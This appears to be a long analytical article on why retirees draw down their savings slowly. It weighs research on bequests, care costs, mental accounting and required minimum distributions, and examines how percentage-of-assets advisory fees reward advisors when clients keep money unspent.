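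However, people have other reasons to avoid this insurance. Typical policies cap the daily benefit and return about 82 cents in benefits for each dollar of premiums. Insurers would turn down an estimated 12 to 23 percent of 65-year-olds. Medicaid also makes private cover a bad deal for many people, because it would otherwise pay some of the same bills. Medicaid shouldn't deter the rich, but Lockwood notes that it is hard to find any group of retirees, however wealthy, in which more than 30 percent have a policy.

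Low demand for annuities doesn't prove that people are thinking of their heirs either, because health risk alone might explain it, as in Reichling and Smetters' model. *Annuitized Wealth and Post-Retirement Saving* (Laitner, Silverman and Stolyarov, 2014) presents another model based on health risk, which also explains why wealth rises among retirees and why bequests are relatively scarce.

Medicaid provides another clue. People who dread relying on it should save hard to avoid it, so the number who end up on it, and at what ages, tells researchers something about how cautious people are. De Nardi, French and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Couples and Singles Save during Retirement?*, fitted a model to both wealth and Medicaid use among Americans over 70. They then removed medical expenses, bequest motives or both, and simulated how much wealth retired households would hold:

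| Removed from the model | 25th percentile of wealth | Median | 75th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expenses | −60.0% | −21.1% | −0.4% | −3.1% |
| Bequest motives | +7.5% | +7.4% | −7.5% | −14.8% |
| Both | −62.5% | −45.4% | −42.3% | −42.5% |

Care costs matter a great deal to households with little wealth and hardly at all to the total. Most households (53 percent) save more for medical expenses than for bequests, but they don't have much money. Richer households have most of the wealth and save more for their heirs. Couples also lean toward bequests, with 69 percent saving more for heirs than for care, while 62 percent of single people do the reverse. (Removing bequest motives *raises* wealth in the lower half because couples no longer give money away at the first death, so widows and widowers start with more.)

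The bottom row shows that removing both motives lowers mean wealth by 42.5 percent, far more than the two separate effects added together. When only one motive is removed, the other is still a reason to keep most of the money. It is therefore misleading to assign one percentage of retirees' savings to care and another to the children.

Savings can pay for care or go to heirs, so a retiree's bank balance doesn't show which purpose the money is kept for. To separate these motives, Ameriks, Caplin and colleagues (2011), in *The Joy of Giving or Assisted Living?*, asked people to imagine winning a prize, such as $100,000, and dividing it between two locked boxes. One box could pay only for their own long-term care, and the other would go to their heirs when they died. The researchers concluded that strong bequest motives are common enough to matter, and that many middle-class retirees spend little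 because they want to avoid care funded by Medicaid.

Studies using different methods reach different conclusions about whether the bequest or precautionary motive is stronger. French and colleagues report that studies of insurance choices tend to find a larger role for bequests, while studies using hypothetical choices tend to find a larger role for precaution.

### Retirees with public health care

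If care costs were the main reason retirees keep their money, they should spend more freely where the state pays for care. Iceland is a useful test because it has comprehensive public health care and pensions that pay a predictable income that rises with prices. *Retirement Puzzles* (Olafsson and Pagel, 2024) used individual transaction records to follow people there through retirement. After they retired, their bank savings rose by 28 percent and their overdraft debt fell by 55 percent, according to the researchers' summary, *Do People Save Enough For Retirement?* Their income fell at retirement, but their spending fell more.

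Medical risk is an unlikely explanation, because these retirees didn't face large bills or start spending more on medication. If they had expected higher costs or a lower income, they would probably have saved more before retiring. Olafsson and Pagel suggest that people struggle to control their spending while they are working and under stress, and manage their money better once they have time to plan.

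The study offers little support for the claim, sometimes drawn from it, that retirees hold on to money irrationally. The changes are modest: savings rise by about $210 a month and overdrafts fall by about $102. The study also covers only the years around retirement, not people's 80s and 90s, when slow drawdown is hardest to explain. If Olafsson and Pagel are right about the cause, the mistake was spending too much before retirement, and the later saving corrects it.

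*Old-Age Saving in a Welfare State* (Andersen, Sigmarsson and Zoega, 2024) uses the tax returns of everyone in Iceland aged 67 and over from 2000 to 2019. The median retiree was still adding to their savings, even though nursing homes are free, and the saving rate rose with age. Parents saved slightly more if they had more children, and less if their adult children saved more themselves. The saving rate also dropped temporarily when a spouse died, as it would if some of the money went to the children. The researchers interpret these patterns as evidence that people are saving for their families.

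They attribute the rise with age instead to younger retirees being healthier and getting more enjoyment from things like travel. If the woman who wants to take a long trip puts it off for fifteen years, she may still have the money but no longer want to go. Someone who saves at 85 because there is nothing she wants to buy isn't necessarily making a mistake, but she may have made one at 70 if she put off things she would have enjoyed then.

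Given the evidence from Iceland, care costs are unlikely to be the only reason retirees keep their money, but they still matter. French and colleagues cite an estimate that differences in health insurance account for a third of the gap in how fast Swedish and American retirees draw down their wealth.

### What people say they are saving for

When researchers ask people directly about reasons to keep money in old age, leaving it to children often ranks low. Alonso-García, Bateman and colleagues (2018), in *Saving Preferences after Retirement*, surveyed people in the Netherlands and Australia about imaginary retired households. Participants recommended how much each household should spend and ranked ten possible reasons for their advice. The Dutch gave most weight to unexpected health and care costs, protecting a surviving partner's standard of living, and enjoying life both now and later.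 Australians emphasized health costs, enjoying life and peace of mind. Neither leaving a bequest to the next generation nor the risk of outliving one's money was among the leading reasons in either country.

These answers are hard to reconcile with models in which bequest motives explain most of the wealth. One reply is that a survey gives a retiree with $20,000 the same weight as one with $2,000,000, so a motive common only among the rich will rank low even if it accounts for much of the money. Horioka and Ventura (2025), in *An Innovative Method for Imputing Household Saving for Individual Motives*, found that the ranking of saving motives in Europe depends greatly on the criterion. Precaution ranks first when they count the households that save for each reason.

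Another reply is that people's stated motives differ from the ones their choices reveal. A widow may honestly say that she is saving in case she gets ill, but refuse to buy an annuity because her son would get nothing if she died early. Kværner's patients and the Singaporeans who accepted lower payments showed by their choices that they cared about their heirs, even if they might have given an interviewer a different motive.

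This reply is convincing for choices with a clear price, but much weaker when the only "choice" is that somebody didn't spend their money. People also leave money in accounts because they never get around to deciding what to do with it, or because they think they shouldn't touch their savings. Calling this a revealed preference for bequests assumes that the person made a decision.

### How much the motives explain

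Precaution and bequests together can explain much of why people save. In *Why Do Households Save and Work?*, Borella, De Nardi and colleagues (2025) extended the analysis of retired households to all of adult life, so that people could also change how much they saved while working. Removing bequest motives lowered total wealth by 23.8 percent, and removing medical expenses lowered it by 13.1 percent. When the only reasons to save were retirement and an uncertain lifespan, wealth fell by 56.9 percent. Estimates of the share due to bequests still vary widely, and Borella and colleagues report a range of 20 to 80 percent in earlier work.

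The close fit between these models and the data does not show that true underspending is small. The models are fitted by assuming that people save the right amount for their own goals, then working out how strong those goals must be to produce the wealth in the data. If some retirees hold on to money out of habit or needless fear, they will appear in the model as unusually cautious or unusually generous. A good fit shows that slow drawdown could be sensible, but the method cannot detect whether it is a mistake.

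It is no safer to infer underspending from a large balance. An 85-year-old with $600,000 may have denied herself for decades, or she may be keeping the money for care because her sister has dementia and she knows what care costs. To measure underspending, researchers would need to know what each retiree wants the money for, which balances don't show. This is why economists who broadly agree on how slowly retirees spend still disagree about how many of them spend too little.

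An advisor is in a better position because they can ask the client what she wants the money for. The woman with $1,000,000 is well above the 75th percentile of wealth in De Nardi and colleagues' model, at a level where bequests matter more than medical bills. If she wants to leave most of it to her children, slow spending may suit her. If she doesn't, she still needs a reserve for care, but she lacks the strongest reason wealthy retirees have for keeping the rest.

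## Why income gets spent and savings do not

Even a retiree who has enough money for care and doesn't plan to leave an inheritance may find it hard to spend her savings. The usual psychological explanation is that people think of income as money to spend and savings as money to protect.

Michael Finke, a professor of wealth management, tells a story about his mother, Mary, in InsuranceNewsNet's *Panel debates how to best give retirement clients 'a license to spend'*. She lived on a pension. When Volkswagen bought back her station wagon after an emissions scandal, Finke urged her to get the Mercedes she had always wanted. She refused because it would have cost more than her pension paid, and taking the rest from savings felt different to her from spending income.

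### Mental accounting

In the life-cycle model, money is fungible, meaning that a dollar is worth the same wherever a person keeps it. Shefrin and Thaler (1988), in *The Behavioral Life-Cycle Hypothesis*, assumed instead that households keep three mental accounts, for current income, existing assets and future income. People are most tempted to spend current income and least tempted to spend future income. Someone might therefore spend nearly all of a $4,000 monthly pension payment but hesitate to take $4,000 from a $1,000,000 account.

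Treating savings as off limits helps people build them up during their working lives. The habit becomes harmful if it continues into retirement, when the savings are meant to be spent.

A withdrawal may also feel like a loss, and people tend to mind losing a sum more than they enjoy gaining it. If a retiree withdraws $50,000 for a kitchen, her statement shows her balance falling from $1,000,000 to $950,000 but doesn't show the kitchen. An annuity payment avoids this discomfort because she has no balance to watch.

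The way savings are described seems to have a large effect on whether people want an annuity. Blanchett and Finke (2025), in *Retirees Spend Lifetime Income, Not Savings*, cite a 2008 experiment in which 21 percent of people preferred an annuity when researchers presented the goal of saving as accumulating wealth, compared with 72 percent when they presented it as income. This is good evidence for the psychological account, although stating a preference for an annuity is easier than buying one with one's own savings.

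### The "license to spend"

In an earlier study, *Guaranteed Income*, Blanchett and Finke (2024) used the HRS to test whether retirees spend more if they hold their wealth as lifetime income. For 725 households that retired during the 2001 to 2015 surveys with at least $100,000 in assets, they calculated how much annuity income each could buy with its savings. They then added Social Security and any pension to get the amount the household could spend every year for life. Between ages 65 and 75, the median household spent about 75 percent of that amount. The share was generally higher for households that already received more of the total as lifetime income.

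Blanchett and Finke measured the difference by lowering the assumed annuity payout until this pattern disappeared, which took a cut of about half. On average, $100,000 of savings could have bought an annuity paying $7,430 a year, but households spent as though it could provide only about $3,700. They concluded that lifetime income gives retirees a "license to spend".

However, $3,700 a year from $100,000 is close to what the 4 percent rule allows. By this study's standard, a retiree who followed the rule exactly would spend only about half of what she could from her savings.

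She could also have a good reason to do so, because an annuity, unlike savings, covers the risk of a long life. Blanchett and Finke estimated that, with bonds returning 4 percent, a very cautious retired couple should withdraw 3.8 percent a year and a less cautious couple 4.9 percent. An annuity would have paid either couple 6.3 percent, so sensible couples without one would spend only 60 to 78 percent as much from the same savings. Actual households spent about 50 percent as much, so fear of outliving one's money could explain between two-fifths and four-fifths of the gap, before counting care costs or heirs. This rough comparison leaves less for psychology to explain than the phrase "license to spend" suggests.

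Blanchett and Finke also asked 2,051 adults whether they would feel more comfortable spending on things like vacations if they had an extra $10,000 a year for life or an extra $140,000 in savings, the price of that income for a 65-year-old woman. The income was chosen by 59.4 percent. But the survey covered adults of all ages, and $10,000 a year for life is worth far more than $140,000 to a 30-year-old. A retiree could also prefer the income without any mental accounting, since under the 4 percent rule she could spend only $5,600 a year from $140,000.

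Another study by Blanchett covered more than 44,000 annuities sold between 2018 and 2021, some of which guaranteed an income for life. Owners with the guarantee were much more likely to make withdrawals, according to the Alliance for Lifetime Income's *Withdrawal Behaviors With and Without Explicit Longevity Protection*. That fits the theory, but people probably choose such a guarantee because they already plan to use it.

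### Spending by source

The 2025 study by Blanchett and Finke is larger and separates more kinds of money. It uses 7,498 observations of 2,500 American households between 2000 and 2018, all with more than $100,000 in financial assets. For each age, and separately for single people and couples, they fitted this equation:

C = a × L + b × W + c × K + d × Q + e × N

C is the household's yearly consumption. L is lifetime income, W is wages, and K is capital income, such as dividends, interest and rent. Q is the balance in tax-deferred retirement accounts, and N is other savings. The coefficient *a* is the estimated share of lifetime income spent, and *d* and *e* are the estimated yearly withdrawal rates from the two kinds of savings.

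The study's abstract puts the share of lifetime income spent at about 80 percent and the introduction puts it at 85. The detailed coefficients for ages 65 to 80 average between 82 and 83 percent for both single people and couples, so "about 80" is fair. The coefficients for wages and capital income are lower, at roughly half. The withdrawal rates, smoothed across ages, are:

| Age | Couple: retirement accounts | Couple: other savings | Single: retirement accounts | Single: other savings |
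|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 2.0% | 2.1% | 3.9% | 3.2% |
| 70 | 2.6% | 2.5% | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| 75 | 3.2% | 2.9% | 4.4% | 3.5% |
| 80 | 3.8% | 3.3% | 4.6% | 3.6% |

Couples aged 65 spend about 2 percent of their savings a year, half what the 4 percent rule allows. The introduction gives a lower figure for single people, 1.9 percent, but this must be a mistake, because the table gives 3.2 to 3.9 percent. The finding of very low spending from savings therefore applies mainly to couples.

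Blanchett and Finke then estimated what would happen if households turned their savings into annuities and spent 80 percent of the payments. Couples would roughly double what they spend from those savings, and single people would spend about a third more. (The introduction puts the overall gain at about 80 percent, but the estimates themselves average 66 percent.)

### Problems with the estimates

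These results fit mental accounting less well than the study's title suggests. Under mental accounting, people should spend wages, dividends and interest as readily as a pension, because all of them are income, but they seem to spend only about half of this money. Blanchett and Finke suggest that taxes and retirement saving reduce spending from wages, and that capital income is too uncertain to rely on. If uncertainty matters that much, retirees may care more about whether money is guaranteed than about whether it counts as income.

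The 2 percent withdrawal rate would also be higher under the usual definition. The 4 percent rule includes any dividends and interest that a retiree spends, but the study counts these as capital income. If a couple's ordinary investments pay 3 percent in dividends and interest and the couple spends half of that, as the study's estimates imply, they spend 1.5 percent of their savings on top of the 2.1 percent, or 3.6 percent in all. The 2024 study had no separate category for capital income, which may partly explain its 3.7 percent figure.

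Another problem with the 80 percent figure is that the equation behind it has no intercept, or constant term. Blanchett and Finke left it out because they reasoned that all spending must come from some resource. But most households have basic living costs that don't vary much with income, and without an intercept the coefficients have to absorb those costs.

Suppose every retired household spends $20,000 on basics plus 40 cents of each dollar of lifetime income. A household with $30,000 of lifetime income spends $32,000, and one with $50,000 spends $40,000. If we fit a line through zero to these two households, the coefficient is 0.87. It looks as if people spend 87 percent of their lifetime income, even though an extra dollar raises their spending by only 40 cents.

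The study's appendices suggest that something like this happened. They include separate estimates for couples with $100,000 to $500,000 in savings, grouped by lifetime income. Averaging the coefficients across age groups, and multiplying them by the midpoint of each income range, gives:

| Lifetime income | Average coefficient | Implied spending at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 to $25,000 | 2.00 | $35,000 |
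| $25,000 to $35,000 | 1.49 | $45,000 |
| $35,000 to $50,000 | 1.10 | $47,000 |
| Over $50,000 | 0.65 | no midpoint |

Nobody can spend 200 percent of their Social Security, so these coefficients must include spending from other sources. Between the two middle groups, lifetime income rises by $12,500 but implied spending rises by only about $2,000. The 80 percent figure may largely reflect that the typical retiree's living costs are a little below their Social Security and pension. (The coefficient for the lowest group is exactly 2.000 at every age, and many others in the same table are exactly zero. This suggests that Blanchett and Finke limited the estimates to between 0 and 2, although they describe their method as ordinary least squares, which has no such limits.)

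To estimate how much households could afford to spend, they based the available withdrawal rate on life expectancy and scaled it so that a 65-year-old couple could take 4 percent and a single person 5 percent. By that standard, the median household underspends at every age. But they cite estimates of a safe rate that range from about 2 to 8 percent, and at the bottom of that range, a couple who withdraw 2.1 percent are not underspending. They also didn't subtract taxes. A retiree who receives $50,000 and pays $6,000 in tax can spend at most 88 percent of what she receives, regardless of how she feels about her savings.

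The equation doesn't control for health, so it can't distinguish couples who are saving for an illness they expect from couples who dislike making withdrawals. People with large savings may also be more frugal than people with pensions. A retired teacher with a good pension never needed to save much, while someone with $800,000 in the bank may have it because she has always disliked spending. Her frugality would explain both the large balance and the low spending, and an annuity might not make her spend more.

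If lifetime income makes people freer with their savings, people with more of that income should draw their balances down faster. Among couples aged 65 to 69 with $100,000 to $500,000 in savings, those with $25,000 to $35,000 of lifetime income withdrew an estimated 2.7 percent from retirement accounts, and those with more than $50,000 withdrew 6 percent. However, the group in between withdrew 10.8 percent, which suggests that these estimates are very noisy. Studies that follow the same households for years have instead found that balances fall more slowly among people with pensions. A pension may lead people to spend more overall while reducing how much they need from their savings.

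In InvestmentNews' *Retirees are wired to not touch their nest eggs, research suggests* (2025), Blanchett said that unless people want to leave a large bequest, many are "denying themselves the opportunity to enjoy life". This may be true of many couples, but the study can't show how many, and his remark leaves out care costs. The two studies are decent evidence that retirees spend guaranteed income more readily than savings, but much weaker evidence that a given retiree would spend twice as much if she bought an annuity.

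### Who funds the research

Both studies come from the Retirement Income Institute, which the Alliance for Lifetime Income launched in 2020. The Alliance is a nonprofit that promotes annuities and is supported by companies in the annuity business (InvestmentNews, *After Rolling Stones tour, annuity group turns to research*, 2020). Its members included insurers such as Allianz Life, Corebridge and Prudential, and asset managers such as J.P. Morgan (Hilton, *LIMRA/LOMA targets consumers with Alliance for Lifetime Income merger*, 2025).

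The Alliance is now part of LIMRA, an insurance industry research group. When the deal closed, LIMRA's president spoke of teaching people the value of "the financial protection our members' products provide" (LIMRA, 2025). Blanchett works for PGIM, Prudential's investment management business, and he and Finke are both fellows of the Institute.

Insurers would gain if retirees followed the studies' advice to turn savings into lifetime income. That doesn't make the findings wrong, and Blanchett and Finke published enough detail for readers to find the problems above. They also recommend delaying Social Security to get larger payments, which earns insurers nothing. Still, it would be good for researchers with no connection to annuity sellers to replicate the results.

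### Required minimum distributions

RMDs offer another way to study retirees' reluctance to make withdrawals, because they are compulsory. They now start at age 73, and the IRS gives the basic formula:

RMD = account balance at the end of the previous year / distribution period

The distribution period falls with age, from 26.5 years at 73 to 24.6 at 75 and 7.8 at 97, according to Bankrate. If the benchmark household retired at 65, it would have $759,000 at 75. With all of that in tax-deferred accounts, its RMD would be $759,000 / 24.6, or about $30,900. That is 4.1 percent of the balance and about $18,700 less than the household would spend under the life-cycle model. Even at 97, the law requires a withdrawal of only about 13 percent.

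RMDs exist to stop people from sheltering money from tax indefinitely. Retirees don't have to spend the money and can pay the tax and put the rest into an ordinary investment account.

Congress suspended RMDs for 2009 after the financial crisis, which let researchers see what people would do without them. *Do Required Minimum Distributions Matter?* (Brown, Poterba and Richardson, 2014) studied about 64,000 customers of TIAA-CREF, a retirement provider for universities and other nonprofits. Just over a third of those who had taken RMDs in 2008 stopped in 2009, compared with 2 to 4 percent in each of the three previous years. The share who stopped was about 24 percent among people with less than $50,000 in their accounts and just over 40 percent among those with more than $250,000.

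For many people, then, the legal minimum was more than they wanted to withdraw. In a later survey, 54 percent of those who had signed up to receive the minimum said they would take less if they could. They may have had reasons other than fear of spending. Among people who had stopped withdrawing, more than 80 percent called tax-free growth or saving on taxes a very important reason, while half said the same of preserving money for old age. Stock prices had also just crashed, which gave people an unusual reason not to sell.

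Customers who used one of TIAA-CREF's own advisers were 6.6 percentage points more likely to stop. Brown and colleagues warn against attributing this difference to the advisers. Some advisers may simply have told clients about the suspension, which 45 percent of survey respondents didn't know about or didn't remember.

Blanchett and Finke go further and argue that RMDs lead people to *spend* more. Part of their evidence is that withdrawal rates rise faster with age for retirement accounts than for other savings. They also cite the published version of the TIAA-CREF study, Brown, Poterba and Richardson's *Do Required Minimum Distribution Rules Matter?* (2017), but Brown and colleagues had noted in 2014 that they observed withdrawals, not spending. If RMDs caused the rise in withdrawal rates, it should begin at about 70½, the age when RMDs started during the years Blanchett and Finke studied.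 Averaging their coefficients for couples gives a withdrawal rate from retirement accounts of 2.1 percent at ages 65 to 69, 1.8 percent at 71 to 75 and 3.6 percent at 76 to 80. The increase comes several years too late to be clear evidence that RMDs caused it.

The evidence is better that people use the RMD as a guide to how much they can afford to spend. About 51 percent of the TIAA-CREF customers surveyed said it gave them some guidance on what they could spend without running out. Morningstar's *Optimizing Retirement Spending* reports that half of the retirees in a more recent study used simple, hands-off strategies, and that withdrawing the RMD was among the most common. But the RMD is a poor spending plan. Brown and colleagues cite an estimate that someone who spends exactly the RMD from age 70 is as badly off as if they had lost 17 to 44 percent of their wealth and spent the rest optimally.

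### What retirees plan to do

Few retirees say they intend to use up their savings. Blanchett and Finke report the answers from EBRI's 2023 Retirement Confidence Survey:

| Plan for savings | Share of retirees |
|---|---|
| Spend them down | 7% |
| Keep them at about the same level | 49% |
| Increase them | 27% |
| Don't know, or have none | 17% |

In the 2020 survey, two-thirds of retirees said they were preserving assets for expenses later in life, while only 30 percent wanted to leave an inheritance. The 2024 study by Blanchett and Finke also reports that 18 percent of retirees planned to spend down their assets. It credits this figure to EBRI, but the 2025 study credits the same percentage to the Society of Actuaries, so it isn't clear which survey it came from.

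These plans are a poor forecast of what people will do. In EBRI's long-run data, most households in every wealth group ended up with less than they had at retirement. Some probably faced expenses they hadn't planned for, and others may have changed their minds. But judging by the surveys, a new client is likely to want an advisor's help keeping her balance where it is.

Blanchett and Finke note that this may create a conflict of interest, since clients who hold on to their wealth leave advisors with more to manage. The woman with $1,000,000 may be relieved if her advisor suggests putting off the kitchen for a year or two, because part of her didn't want to touch the money anyway, though she might object or ask for a second opinion if he pushed a risky investment. She could be satisfied with the delay even if it was bad advice. Nobody could tell from her account balance whether he had influenced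 her, because her own reluctance could have led to the same balance.

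## How a percentage fee rewards holding money

An advisor who charges a percentage fee earns money every year on whatever the client hasn't spent. If the client spends slowly, the advisor's extra income is small at first but builds up because the money left in the account keeps growing.

### What slow spending is worth to an advisor

Suppose the benchmark household's advisor charges 1 percent of whatever is left after each year's withdrawal. Write f for the fee rate and A₁, A₂ and so on for the balances he charges it on. Over 30 years he earns:

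Total fees = f × (A₁ + A₂ + … + A₃₀)

There is a shortcut that avoids adding up 30 balances. The investments return 4 percent a year after inflation, of which the advisor takes 1 and the household keeps 3, so his fees always come to a third of the household's own growth. That growth equals the final balance, plus everything the household withdrew, minus the $1,000,000 it started with:

Total fees = (final balance + total withdrawals − $1,000,000) / 3

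If the household withdraws C at the start of each year, then:

Final balance = $1,000,000 × 1.03³⁰ − C × (1.03 + 1.03² + … + 1.03³⁰) = $2,427,262 − 49.003 × C

A household that spends $40,000 a year therefore ends with about $467,000. Its total withdrawals are $1,200,000, so the advisor earns ($467,000 + $1,200,000 − $1,000,000) / 3, or about $222,000. Here is the same calculation for three levels of spending, in today's dollars:

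| Yearly spending | Fee in year 1 | Fee in year 21 | Total fees over 30 years | Left after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $9,800 | $12,300 | $349,000 | $1,447,000 |
| $40,000 | $9,600 | $6,600 | $222,000 | $467,000 |
| $49,533 | $9,500 | $3,900 | $162,000 | $0 |

The household that spends $20,000 a year pays its advisor more than twice as much as the one that follows the life-cycle model. But the difference in the first year is only about $300, which an advisor might not notice. Most of the gain comes decades later, and the advisor collects it only if the client is still alive and hasn't left. If the client dies after 15 years, slow spending has earned the advisor about $41,000 extra, compared with $187,000 over the full 30 years.

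For a single withdrawal, the loss is easy to work out. An extra $1,000 taken out at the start would have earned the advisor $10 in the first year and 3 percent more each year after that:

$10 × (1 + 1.03 + 1.03² + … + 1.03²⁹) = $476

This adds up fees from different years without discounting the later ones. At a discount rate of 3 percent, they are worth $300 today.

If the woman who wants $50,000 for a kitchen and a trip would otherwise never have touched the money, withdrawing it would therefore reduce her advisor's fees by about $23,800 over 30 years. The loss is much smaller if she was going to spend it eventually. If she takes the $50,000 now and spreads the other $950,000 evenly over 30 years, her advisor earns 5 percent, or about $8,100, less than the $162,000 he would have earned under the benchmark plan. The fee gives him some reason to prefer that she spend the money later, and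 a much stronger reason to prefer that she never spend it.

Blanchett and Finke (2023), in *Fees vs Commissions with Annuities*, calculated what a 1 percent yearly fee would be worth as a single charge on the day of retirement. For a 30-year retirement with a 6 percent return, the fee equals 13.8 percent of a retiree's savings if she withdraws $5,000 a year from $100,000, 11.3 percent if she withdraws $6,000, and 9.2 percent if she withdraws $7,000. In the first case, the account earns about 5 percent after the fee, which covers the $5,000 withdrawal, so the balance stays at about $100,000 and the advisor collects about $1,000 a year for 30 years. A client who withdraws $7,000 a year pays less in fees, but her account would run out after about 26 years.

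### Decisions that change the fee

Withdrawals are only one of the decisions that affect an advisor's pay. Bert Whitehead, an advisor who favors flat fees, listed others in *There are conflicts inherent in assets-under-management pricing* (InvestmentNews, 2011), including mortgages, annuities and gifts to children. He thought these conflicts were more serious than a stockbroker's, because more money could be at stake than in a single trade. But he offered no data on what advisors recommended.

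Six decisions matter most to retirees. In each one, the choice that earns the advisor more may also be right for the client:

| Decision | Choice that earns the advisor more | A good reason to choose it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| How much to withdraw | Less | She may live long or need expensive care |
| Whether to buy an annuity | Don't buy | She is in poor health |
| Whether to pay off a mortgage | Keep the mortgage | Its interest rate is very low |
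| Whether to give money away now | Wait | She may need the money herself |
| When to claim Social Security | Early | She is unlikely to live long |
| Whether to move a workplace retirement account to the advisor | Move it | Her employer's plan is expensive |

**Annuities.** If the woman with $1,000,000 spends $300,000 on an annuity, her advisor loses $3,000 in the first year. Over 30 years he loses about $48,600, assuming she spends the other $700,000 on the benchmark schedule. A salesperson on commission has the opposite incentive. Blanchett and Finke put a typical commission on a variable annuity at 6 percent, which would be $18,000 on the same purchase. (They point out that the insurer pays this and doesn't deduct it from the customer's premium, but an insurer still has to recover its costs through the price of its products.)

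Lost fees are one of several reasons advisors may avoid annuities. InvestmentNews' *Mitigating the 3 common conflicts of AUM fiduciaries* also mentions compliance rules and the limited knowledge of insurance among planners who charge a percentage fee. In *Lifetime Income Guarantees Aren't Free*, Blanchett and Finke (2022) report that the simplest kind of annuity, which starts paying a lifetime income straight away, made up only about 2.5 percent of annuity sales in 2021. They attribute this largely to customers' dislike of handing over a large sum for good. Salespeople on commission had an incentive to sell annuities of some kind, so the percentage fee can't be the only thing keeping retirees away from the simplest ones.

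When a client uses savings to pay off a $200,000 mortgage, an advisor who charges 1 percent of assets loses $2,000 in fees in the first year. The loss shrinks over time, because a client who keeps the mortgage has to make the payments, often from the same account. Keeping a low-rate mortgage can be good advice, but the fee makes that less likely. Suppose bonds pay 5 percent and the mortgage costs 4.5 percent. Ignoring tax, the client gains half a percent a year by keeping the mortgage and holding bonds. If she pays her advisor 1 percent to hold the bonds, she loses half a percent instead. An advisor who compares the two rates without subtracting his fee will wrongly recommend keeping the mortgage, which also earns him more.

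Giving $50,000 to a daughter reduces the advisor's fee as much as spending $50,000 on a new kitchen. If the client intends the money for her daughter anyway, waiting means the advisor collects a fee on it every year until the client dies. The daughter might have preferred to have it at 35, when she was buying a house, instead of at 60. But a parent who later needs a nursing home can't easily ask for the gift back.

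Monthly Social Security benefits are larger the later a person claims, up to age 70. Someone due $30,000 a year at 67 would get $21,000 by claiming at 62, or $37,200 by waiting until 70. People who stop work early and wait to claim have to live on their savings in the meantime.

Suppose this person retires at 62 and wants to spend the same amount each year regardless of when they claim Social Security. Waiting until 70 to claim means withdrawing an extra $21,000 a year for eight years and $16,200 a year less after that. With the benchmark's 3 percent growth, the account stays smaller than it would have been until about age 84, by which time the advisor has lost about $21,500 in fees. After that, the account is larger and the advisor earns more. An advisor who expects a client to live to 100 could therefore gain from advising them to wait, but might well retire before receiving the extra fees.

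Many clients don't want to wait either. A financial planner interviewed by AARP, the American organization for older people, said clients take comfort in seeing their savings on a statement, though he urges those who can afford to wait to do so. Advice to claim early isn't proof of bias. CFA Institute (2026), a professional body for investment managers, argues that wealthy clients can often expect more wealth after tax if they claim at 62 or at full retirement age and invest conservatively. It treats waiting until 70 mainly as insurance against a long life. A study covered by ThinkAdvisor (2024) found that claiming ages vary with the type of advisor a household uses, but that alone doesn't show that advisors' pay is the reason.

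**Workplace accounts.** If a client has $400,000 in a former employer's retirement plan, her advisor usually earns nothing on it. He earns $4,000 a year if she moves it to an account he manages. The move itself doesn't make her richer, and unlike the other five decisions, it doesn't involve spending, giving or insuring anything. The fee rewards the balance the advisor manages, which may be quite different from the client's wealth. Similarly, his fee falls if she withdraws savings to buy a larger home and rises if she sells her house and gives him the proceeds to invest.

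### How regulators and firms describe the conflict

US regulators define a conflict of interest broadly, as an interest that might incline an advisor, knowingly or not, to give advice that isn't disinterested. The SEC's *Standards of Conduct for Broker-Dealers and Investment Advisers Conflicts of Interest* (2022) lists common sources of conflict, including pay based on the assets a firm gathers or manages, and rewards for individual employees who accumulate assets or retain clients. The bulletin gives the views of SEC staff and has no legal force. The staff also write that every advisory firm has some conflicts, so the inclusion of percentage fees doesn't mean they are especially bad.

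Since 2020, advisory firms that serve ordinary investors have had to give them a short written summary of services, fees and conflicts, known as Form CRS. In its instructions for the form, printed in the Federal Register (2019), the SEC suggests that a firm with an asset-based fee could tell clients that they pay more when they have more in their accounts, and that the firm "may therefore have an incentive" to encourage them to add to their accounts.

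Firms can adapt this example wording, but they must describe the conflicts their main fees create. The example concerns money going in, so a retiree would have to work out for herself that the same incentive applies to money coming out. The word "may" is odd, since the incentive follows directly from the fee. In 2022 the SEC's own staff told firms that telling clients a conflict "may" exist isn't specific enough when the conflict does exist.

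The Certified Financial Planner Board of Standards, a private body that certifies planners, addresses retirement more directly. Its *Conflicts of Interest FAQs* (2025) describes the incentive to keep assets under management instead of "paying off debt, beginning decumulation or using funds for other purposes". A certified planner must tell clients if advising them to leave money in an account would earn him more than advising them to withdraw it. The Board adds that a conflict exists whether or not the planner acts on it.

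The Board's earlier *Guide to Managing Material Conflicts of Interest* (2022) explains why some of these conflicts are hard to remove. A firm can pay its planners the same amount whichever fund they recommend. It can't as easily do so when a client uses her savings to clear a debt, because the firm then earns little or nothing on that money. The guide still lists percentage fees among the arrangements that can help manage conflicts, because the fee depends less on which investment a planner recommends. That reasoning applies to choosing a fund, but it's not much help to a client deciding whether to take money out.

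Mercer Advisors, a large advisory company, acknowledges on its website that its fee can bias its advice against paying down debt, making large charitable gifts and buying certain annuities. It says it manages this by checking each recommendation against the client's whole financial plan. The admission is useful evidence of the incentive because the company gains nothing by exaggerating the conflict, but the company doesn't say that its advisors have acted on it.

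### Finke's fiduciary argument

A fiduciary has a legal duty to put a client's interests first. People usually discuss this duty in connection with bad investments or excessive charges. Michael Finke extended it to unspent money in *Is Underspending a Fiduciary Problem?*, published in Advisor Perspectives in January 2024.

He starts from a pie chart that William Sharpe used to compare spending plans. A retiree's savings can go to her own spending, to her heirs or to fees. We can draw the same pie for the benchmark household by valuing every payment on the day of retirement at the 4 percent return, so that the slices add up to its original $1,000,000:

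| Yearly spending | Spent by the household | Left to heirs | Paid to the advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 36% | 45% | 19% |
| $40,000 | 72% | 14% | 14% |
| $49,533 | 89% | 0% | 11% |

Finke argues that most people get more satisfaction from spending money, or giving it away while they are alive, than from leaving it behind. A plan that leaves a large inheritance serves a client badly if she doesn't care much about leaving one.

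He especially criticizes fixed rules such as the 4 percent rule because they don't let retirees spend more when markets do well. If the household that spends $40,000 a year earns 6 percent after fees instead of 3, it ends with about $2.4 million, and its advisor collects about $432,000 instead of $222,000. All the benefit goes to the heirs and the advisor, even though the household took all the investment risk.

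Finke asks why an advisor would fight a client's thrift only to "get paid less for their troubles". Retirees feel proud of a growing balance and dislike thinking about death. An advisor who recommends an annuity, or just more spending, has to overcome these feelings and then accept lower pay. Finke notes that advisors have become more willing to recommend annuities because newer ones pay them a fee, so they give up less income.

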